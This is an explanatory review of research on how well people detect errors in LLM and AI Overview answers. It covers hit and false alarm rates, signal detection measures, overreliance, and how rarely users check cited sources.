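# How well users detect errors in LLM answers, and how uncorrected errors shape what they learn

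## What it means to catch an error in an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to what people type. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and one writes the AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Most of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and the reader usually has to notice which. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how well people do this and what happens when they don't. A reader who misses an error may go on believing the wrong answer and may also give it a good rating, which companies can then use to train the next model.

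When someone asked Google what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. This example comes from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article.

Suppose a reader wants the year for a photo caption. 1987 looks plausible, so she will suspect it only if she knows something about the museum or habitually doubts dates. If she does suspect it, she can check the three links in the Overview. One leads to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella that doesn't give an opening date, another to a travel blog that is vague about it, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gives both 1986 and 1987. She then has to decide which year is right. If she rejects 1987, she can write 1986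 in the caption, and she may or may not report the mistake to Google. When a friend asks her about the museum a month later, 1987 could still be the year she remembers.

A user can stop the error at any of these points, and stopping it at one does not determine what happens at the others. *Detection*, the point in the middle, means judging a wrong answer to be wrong, whatever the user does next. *Verification* means checking the answer against something outside it, such as a newspaper archive or a sum worked by hand. *Override* means giving an answer different from the model's. A user can verify an answer and still be fooled, for example if she sees only the 1987 on that Wikipedia page. She can also detect an error without verifying the answer if she already knows the facts.

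### Trust, reliance and two awkward users

*Trust* is a user's belief or attitude about how dependable the model is. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the model's answer or adopting it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes a similar distinction and notes earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. *Overreliance* is adopting an answer that is wrong. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is also an action rather than a feeling. They argue that trust shapes the intention to rely, but so does the wish to save time and reduce workload.

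An analyst who asks a chatbot for an inflation figure might think the number looks too low but, with ten minutes until her meeting, paste it into her slide anyway. If the figure is wrong, she has both detected the error and overrelied on the answer. Researchers would class her as a sceptic if they surveyed her opinions but as a believer if they logged her actions.

The opposite case is a man who rejects the Marley date because he thinks chatbots always get dates wrong. He is right to reject 1987, so by the definition above he has detected the error, but he would have rejected 1986 just as quickly. Nobody could tell him apart from an expert on Marley's life from this one answer, so a study of error detection has to include right answers as well as wrong ones.

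Users who reject a model's answer do not necessarily replace it with a better one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from older models. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

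*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, discusses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. This definition would exclude both the analyst, who could tell the difference but did not act on it, and the man who distrusts dates, who acted without being able to tell.

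### Different studies count different things

Most published rates measure a single stage of a process that runs from suspicion to memory, and the stage varies between studies. Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. In the trivia version, they told participants not to look anything up. Their results therefore measure how people judge an answer from the text alone, not whether they would have checked it at home or complained.

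In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people overrode a chatbot's answers. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the wrong answer on a random selection of puzzles. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. But participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, so they overrode a wrong answer on about 11% of those puzzles. Neither the 20.2% nor the 11% is a detection rate, because a participant could doubt the chatbot and still submit its answer. The 11% is also based partly on puzzles where participants never opened the chat and so had no wrong answer to detect.

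Measures of reliance have a similar problem. The simplest one counts how often a person's final answer matches the model's, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this lumps together people who followed the model and people who would have given the same answer unaided. Some researchers therefore collect an answer before showing the model's. They can then report the *switch fraction*, which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's, or the *weight of advice*, which is how far they move towards it. Someone who guesses 1983 for the Marley museum, sees the model's answer of 1987 and settles on 1985 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. Relying on a wrong answer has brought her closer to the truth, and a strict count of adopted errors would leave her out because her final answer differs from the model's.

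Studies can use the same terms with different meanings. In this report, the *hit rate* is the share of wrong answers that the user flags as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the user flags as wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and includes only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. A high false alarm rate therefore indicates a credulous person in that paper but a suspicious one in this report.

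### How often current models are wrong

The importance of catching errors depends partly on how common they are. The Marley answer came from a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran at the request of The New York Times. Oumi searched Google with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, fairly hard factual questions that OpenAI compiled. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to its newer model, Gemini 3. Google's own testing found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time, and the company told the Times that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

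Google also objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a version whose answers Google has fact-checked. This answers the objection about mistakes but not the one about searches, because the checked version draws on the same questions. The 9% figure is probably too high for ordinary searches.

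Webb also reports that, among 1,609 overviews whose cited passages Oumi could retrieve, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had every claim supported by the cited sources. An unsupported claim can still be true, but a careful reader who followed the links would often have found that they did not support everything in a correct overview. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because Oumi sells tools for this sort of analysis and used AI models as judges, with people checking small samples by hand.

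For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then grouped the prompts into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on each of four runs. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that test. These results don't reflect everyday error rates, because a prompt was included only if at least one model on a test panel had answered it incorrectly.

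The results show that asking again exposes a larger share of a weak model's errors than of a strong one's. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of prompts. Almost all its mistakes were on prompts it kept getting wrong, so a user who repeated one of those questions would rarely have seen the correct answer. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the comparison, the same two figures are 68.7% and 83.6%.

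Some tasks produce far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms where human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The tutors flagged five as factually wrong, about 0.1%. Short prompts to a pupil leave less room for factual error than trivia does. This figure includes only the errors the tutors noticed, so the model's true error rate was higher if they missed any.

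### A worked example

Suppose a user reads 100 answers and 10 are wrong, a rate close to Oumi's figure for AI Overviews. She flags 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Right answers | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 6.5 | 93.5 | 100 |

Suppose a user reviews 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. Her hit rate is 20% and her false alarm rate is 5%. On average, she accepts 93.5 answers, of which 8 are wrong, or 8.6%. Her checking has therefore lowered the error rate only slightly from the 10% she would have had by accepting everything. About two-thirds of the answers she doubts are correct.

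Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates two things that these rates mix together. The theory supposes that every answer gives the reader some sense of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong answers, though the two groups overlap. She flags an answer when that sense passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold, and so expresses her general readiness to call an answer wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

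d′ = z(H) − z(F)  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Since z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, this user's sensitivity is about 0.80, where 0 would mean she could not tell wrong answers from right ones. Her criterion is 1.24, and a positive value means she is reluctant to object.

Suppose she becomes more suspicious but no better informed. If she lowers her threshold until she flags half of the wrong answers, then at the same sensitivity she will also flag about 21% of the right ones. She catches 5 errors instead of 2, but also flags 19 right answers instead of 4.5. The share of errors among the answers she accepts falls to 6.6%. A study that reported only her hit rate would show it rising from 20% to 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in skill. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of workplace AI use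 reward suspicion if they score only the errors caught, so a fair test should also include statements that are surprising but true. They also warn that a test usually contains few errors, and someone who catches all or none of them gets an infinite d′. The usual correction adds half a case to each count, so that catching 3 errors out of 3 becomes 3.5 out of 4.

How suspicious should she be? By a plain count of mistaken verdicts, her original behaviour is worse than never doubting anything. She makes 12.5 wrong calls (8 misses and 4.5 false alarms), and a person who accepted all 100 answers would make 10. Doubt pays only if a missed error costs more than a needless objection. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best threshold. She should flag an answer when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong answer than from a right one by at least this factor:

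(share right ÷ share wrong) × (value of leaving a right answer alone + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With 90 right answers to 10 wrong and all outcomes weighted equally, the factor is 9. Her actual threshold corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, which makes sense if a missed error is a little over three times as bad as a false alarm. If models improve until 1 answer in 100 is wrong, the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 9 to 99. A reader whose stakes have not changed should then doubt answers less, and she will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

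In many experiments, users rate their confidence in an answer instead of judging it right or wrong. Sensitivity can then be measured by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Among 100 answers with 10 errors, there are 900 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the user in the example would score about 0.71 if her confidence followed the same normal curves. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between each band's average confidence and its share of right answers, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

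Good calibration does not imply good sensitivity. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Likewise, a reader who says she is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, 90 of which are correct, has the overall rate exactly right but cannot point to any of the errors.

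### Why an error gets past

The table doesn't show why the user accepted eight wrong answers. She may have been unable to recognise the errors, however carefully she read. She may have been able to recognise them but not have checked. Or the evidence that the answers were wrong may not have been available until later.

In another answer in the Times article, the AI Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him among its 165 inductees. Anyone could have caught the error by following the link and searching for his name, so missing it would clearly be a failure to look. The Marley date is harder to classify. A reader who followed all three links would still have been unsure, and would have needed a Jamaican newspaper from 1986 to settle the matter. Whether missing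 that error counts as an inability or a failure to look depends on how much effort it is fair to expect of someone writing a caption.

Sometimes other people have already done the work needed to catch an error. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, had seen a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. A *Daily Mail* headline directly below it mentioned the mystery surrounding his death. Punwasi needed hardly any effort and no special knowledge of wrestling to catch the error.

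Users can also miss an error because the evidence arrives late, which is different from being unable to spot it or not looking. If a chatbot assures a gardener that a young fig tree will survive the winter outdoors, the gardener can't find out whether this is true of that tree until spring. By then the *feedback window*, the period in which a rating or correction can still be recorded or used, may well have closed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats spotting faulty AI output as signal detection, lists several reasons human overseers miss cues, including poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and deficits of attention, motivation and training. Lack of training is a kind of inability, and lapses of attention or motivation are ways of not looking. All of these reasons concern cues that are already there to be noticed, but the gardener has none before the frost.

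Whether an experiment can separate these causes depends on its design. Steyvers and colleagues came close to isolating recognition by forbidding participants to look anything up. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people can solve by thinking, so participants who followed the faulty chatbot may have been unable to work out the answer or may not have tried. Both teams knew the correct answers before their experiments began, and neither could measure whether people catch errors that only become apparent much later.

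## How well people tell right answers from wrong ones when asked

People may miss an error because it never occurs to them to doubt the answer, as may have happened to some of those who followed Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot. Experimenters can remove this cause by asking participants outright whether an answer is correct. Participants can still skim and guess, but a miss is much more likely to mean that they looked at a wrong answer and couldn't see what was wrong with it.

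### Confidence in exam and trivia answers

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' confidence in each answer with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

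In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Their AUC was 0.589 for GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM 2 and 0.592 for GPT-4o. The models' own confidence was more accurate, with AUCs of 0.751, 0.746 and 0.781.

Under the normal-curve assumptions of the worked example above, a reader with an AUC of 0.59 who flags 5% of right answers will catch only about 9% of wrong ones. A reader who could see the model's confidence and used it to decide which answers to flag, again flagging 5% of right ones, would catch about a quarter of the wrong ones.

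Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but this may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy. The AUC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how a person ranks the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

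In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations for another 179 participants. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty the model expressed and with the length of the explanation, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

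To simulate wording that matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the estimates where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, participants' calibration and AUC both moved closer to the model's, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Someone who learns that answer B is doubtful still has to choose between A, C and D, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time.

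All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which an assistant argued for true or false claims on factual questions. False claims persuaded people less often than true ones, so participants could tell them apart to some extent, but the difference was smaller than in an earlier experiment that used debates.

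Yona and colleagues have since reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUCs for model confidence fall between 0.70 and 0.85, about the same range as in Steyvers's experiment. They also show that confidence scores this accurate are of limited use for screening out errors. In their example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Even a reader who could see exactly how confident a model was would still miss many errors.

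It's also less clear now which measure of confidence a model's wording should match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether its answer was right. Confidence calculated from the model's probabilities, the kind Steyvers and colleagues used, no longer separated right answers from wrong ones consistently better than stated confidence did. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models and more accurate models were not always better calibrated.

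### Flaws in the reasoning

An answer can be right even though its explanation is wrong. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainee GPs, counts this as one type of hallucination, alongside wrong answers with bad explanations and wrong answers with good ones. A reader who checks only the answer will miss an error in the explanation.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such flaws. They had a model reason step by step about whether the behaviour in 400 social situations, each shown with a picture and a short description, was morally acceptable. They checked that the reasoning was sound, then damaged some of it by removing a step the conclusion needed (omission), reversing an earlier claim (contradiction), or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the text (hallucination). Each of 800 participants saw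 one case and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with a hallucination and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. A reader can point to a contradiction or hallucination in the text, but to notice an omission she has to work out what the argument needed, and she may fill in the missing step herself without realising it. Park and colleagues point out that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they didn't really miss an error.

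Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six current models. The models were poor at finding omissions too, catching only 31% when asked generally whether there was an error. When the prompt listed the types of error to look for, they caught 79%, with no increase in false alarms. Nobody has tried giving such a list to people in this experiment. If it helped them as much, many of the omissions they missed would be ones they could have found had they known to look for them.

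People who agreed with the model's moral verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). Participants who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 average among people who read sound reasoning, while those who caught an error averaged 3.30. Agreement might make readers careless, but noticing a flaw could equally well put them off the verdict. The researchers measured agreement and error detection at the same sitting and do not claim to know which came first.

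The researchers did control the verdicts, which allows a better test. For each situation, they prepared one version with the verdict that matched the benchmark's label and one with the opposite verdict. The table shows how often participants reported an error in each version and the sensitivity those rates imply.

| Reasoning | Right verdict: reported an error | Right verdict: d′ | Wrong verdict: reported an error | Wrong verdict: d′ |
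|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

When the verdict was wrong, participants caught many more of the real errors but also reported far more errors that weren't there. Their sensitivity didn't rise and may have fallen. The apparent fall depends on very few people, because the 4% false-alarm rate probably represents only about four participants. If eight had raised a false alarm, the d′ for contradictions would be the same in both columns. It is also odd to call an argument sound when it reaches the wrong conclusion, so some of the 27% may have had a point. Still, the table provides no evidence that people who dislike a verdict become better at finding errors in the reasoning, and the main change is that they report errors more readily.

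For *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate chatbot answers on several criteria over three rounds. Raters often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and they relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks grew denser.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of the neutrally worded ones and 40.5% of the confidently worded ones. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so they don't show whether confident wording made people worse at spotting errors or just less inclined to report any.

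### Small errors and large ones

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared minor and major errors in answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The correct answer was that it passes through the digestive system. The version with a minor error added that gum often blocks the intestines and needs medical attention. In the version with a major error, the gum wrapped itself around the internal organs and caused uncontrollable laughter.

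The 191 participants who had no search results rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. On average, they gave correct answers 3.98, answers with minor errors 3.66 and answers with major errors 3.01. They could tell the three apart, but they rated answers with minor errors only about a third of a point below correct ones, and answers with major errors near the middle of the scale. They were also less confident in their ratings of minor errors than of major ones, so they may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to identify it.

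Errors of degree show the same pattern. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos. The researchers planted wrong scores among its correct ones and asked experts whether they agreed with each. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. But the paper reports a high AUC, meaning that the experts generally agreed less with the wrong scores than with the right ones. They seem to have been able to tell the difference but reluctant to disagree outright. They were even more reluctant to change their own ratings, which they did in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

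People can do much better than this on some material. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants each judged 120 items while researchers recorded their brain activity, and 84% of their judgments were correct. They did best on errors in how things relate to each other and slightly worse on errors in a thing's attributes. The 84% includes correct content they accepted as well as errors they caught, so it isn't the share of errors caught, but it is well above guessing. How well people recognise AI errors depends a great deal on the kind of error and on who is judging.

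### Programmers, patients and doctors

Programmers have an advantage over most users because they can run the code in an answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) gave 12 people with programming experience questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. Participants could search the web, read documentation and test the code, and all of them tested some. They still missed 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Seven participants attributed this to ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise.

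This result is now mainly of historical interest. In the same paper, the researchers found mistakes in 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers, and a current model's errors may be easier or harder to spot. The experiment was also small and lasted 20 minutes per person. The paper doesn't report how often participants marked correct answers as wrong, which matters because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so a participant who distrusted every answer would have been right five times out of eight.

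Patients usually can't test a medical answer the way a programmer can test code by running it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website, and also generated answers with a language model. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This sounds suitably cautious, and a layperson has no obvious reason to doubt it.

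Four physicians graded the model's answers, which the researchers then split into high and low accuracy. Lay participants who did not know where an answer came from rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be quite likely to follow them. This is weaker evidence that people miss errors than it seems, partly because an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician called it wrong, for example if three marked it "maybe" and one marked it "yes". The doctors' answers also set a low bar for trustworthiness, because they were hasty forum posts, some with spelling mistakes. And participants rated how much they trusted each answer, which isn't the same as judging whether it was wrong.

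More recent work on medical advice is somewhat more encouraging. In *But it sounded confident*, people generally recognised accurate advice from a chatbot and often recognised inaccurate advice. They were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Missing errors in seemingly low-risk cases is a problem because a patient who wrongly thinks a symptom is harmless has the most to gain from noticing that the chatbot is wrong.

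People with medical training also miss many errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex clinical cases. If half the items were hallucinations, 55% is barely better than guessing. An older experiment, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, gave 50 GPs diagnoses of skin lesions from a fictitious AI tool that was not a language model. Correct diagnoses from the tool raised the GPs' accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the tool was wrong, only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with it.

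### What expertise buys

Some evidence suggests that people who know a subject are better at catching errors in it. GPs who knew dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong diagnoses. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), where people took a test with an AI assistant, experts were more likely than novices to recognise its hallucinations and ignore them. Less knowledgeable people used the assistant to learn the material, while experts mainly used it to check answers they already had, so they could compare its answers with their own.

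Neither result shows whether experts are better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more sceptical of both. A GP with dermatology training might reject more of the tool's correct diagnoses as well as more of its wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues could separate sensitivity from scepticism by comparing AUCs. They divided participants by how well they expected to do on questions in each subject, and found no clear difference between the groups with either GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for those who rated themselves higher and 0.579 for the others. But the groups were based on how much people thought they knew. The median participant expected to get between 30% and 45% right, depending on the subject, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there can't have been many real experts in the sample. The Stack Overflow experiment found no significant link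 between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but it also relied on self-ratings and had only 12 participants.

Specialists can be more lenient than trainees when judging chatbot answers. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, six specialists and trainees rated answers from four chatbots to 40 clinical scenarios without knowing which chatbot had written them. The specialists gave higher marks throughout and were five times as likely to call an answer harmless. The paper suggests that they may have unintentionally overlooked conflicting or inaccurate information, perhaps because they could supply the correct details themselves. They may also have judged harmlessness more accurately than the trainees, or, with so few raters, the difference could reflect individual temperament.

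Being willing to think hard doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Nahar and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed it more gave lower accuracy ratings to the major errors but not to the minor ones. They were also more confident in their ratings, whether or not they were better at the task.

On balance, knowing a subject probably helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, while feeling knowledgeable about it does not. The evidence that knowledge helps is limited, since it comes mostly from small studies that don't report how often people mistake right answers for wrong ones.

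### Are laboratory questions too hard?

Most people ask chatbots about their own jobs, their own code and emails they have just written, rather than test questions like the MMLU one about colliding carts. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* suggests that errors may be easier to catch outside medicine because users often have the background knowledge to check what they read. If so, experiments with unfamiliar questions underestimate how well people detect errors.

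Some experiments are open to this objection. EndoAI (2026) describes a trial in which medical students answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, some of them with misleading AI explanations. The students had not yet begun their main clinical training, and those who received no explanation got only 21% right, about what they would get by guessing among five options. People who know so little about a question have almost no way to recognise a bad explanation.

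Real conversations also contain errors that such experiments leave out, in which the answer conflicts with the user's input, as when a chatbot summarises a letter and gets the sender's request wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges between users and chatbots and found hallucinations in 251 of them. The answer conflicted with facts about the world in 157 of these, and with the user's input in 85, about a third. To catch an error of this second type, the user only needs to compare the answer with the input.

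People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. The questions in Nahar's experiment were ordinary ones about health, law and money, yet participants had trouble spotting the minor errors. A programmer may catch a chatbot's mistake about her code but miss one about her pension. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* mostly reported hallucinations in coding and technical subjects, but they could have met just as many in other subjects without noticing.

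The same difficulty affects surveys that ask people whether they detect errors in everyday use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a clue that is missing when a wrong answer is well written. In a US survey of 1,503 people for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but a person can believe this without knowing which answers are wrong.

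The objection is therefore right about tasks where users know the subject or supplied the material themselves, but much weaker for questions they asked because they didn't know the answer. Laboratory experiments also make errors easier to detect, because the experimenter asks participants to judge every answer. At home, users must decide for themselves which answers to check.

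## Why people accept answers without checking them

Someone who never compares a chatbot's answers with another source will miss errors that she could easily have recognised.

### How often people check

Google searches provide the largest record. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

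Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because a user may click just to read more or catch an error without clicking, as Punwasi did when he spotted the Hulk Hogan error from a headline. The comparison also doesn't prove that summaries make people click less, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Even so, readers could have caught the error about Yo-Yo Ma only by opening a cited source or searching elsewhere, and hardly anyone opens the sources.

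People check much more when an experimenter makes it easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. Three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited. On each question, 36% to 38% of participants opened no other source.

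The share who don't check is probably higher in ordinary use, because these participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, knew that the extension was recording them and had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may also have been unusual.

Checking was largely habitual. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and only 54 on some. Yet 115 wrote afterwards that they had checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. A few of them may have used other AI tools, which the researchers counted separately, but many people seem to think they check more selectively than they do. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

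Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They opened web pages somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was a poor predictor of whether the answer was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong.

Experts don't check everything either. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. The participants didn't know the study was about verification. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, which the authors warn may never happen.

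In another finding, six participants noticed inaccuracies but let them pass, which is harder to classify as a failure to look. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of a model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, and decided that the error didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where the paper's data came from, because that was central to her task.

Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust LLMs but used them because they were useful. Low trust therefore doesn't guarantee careful checking, at least among people with a deadline. People could also stop checking after one answer held up. One participant looked up a quotation, found it more or less accurate, and accepted the next two without looking. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and thinking aloud only captures decisions that people are aware of making, so it misses answers they accept without thinking.

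Conversation logs avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than users in the others, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. However, they gave more instructions and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

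People may check less when a piece of work looks finished, but Anthropic also suggests two less worrying explanations. Users can run code or show a draft to a colleague, and neither check appears in the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less for the layout of a web page than for a legal question. Researchers can't tell from the logs which explanations are right, because the logs don't show which of Claude's statements were wrong.

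*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, describes how people behave when they use a chatbot carelessly. The researchers planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants who let more of the errors into their final work tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections at once, while those who let in fewer read the instructions first and edited what they had pasted. Some participants hesitated over a planted error but checked it only by asking the chatbot, and then accepted it.

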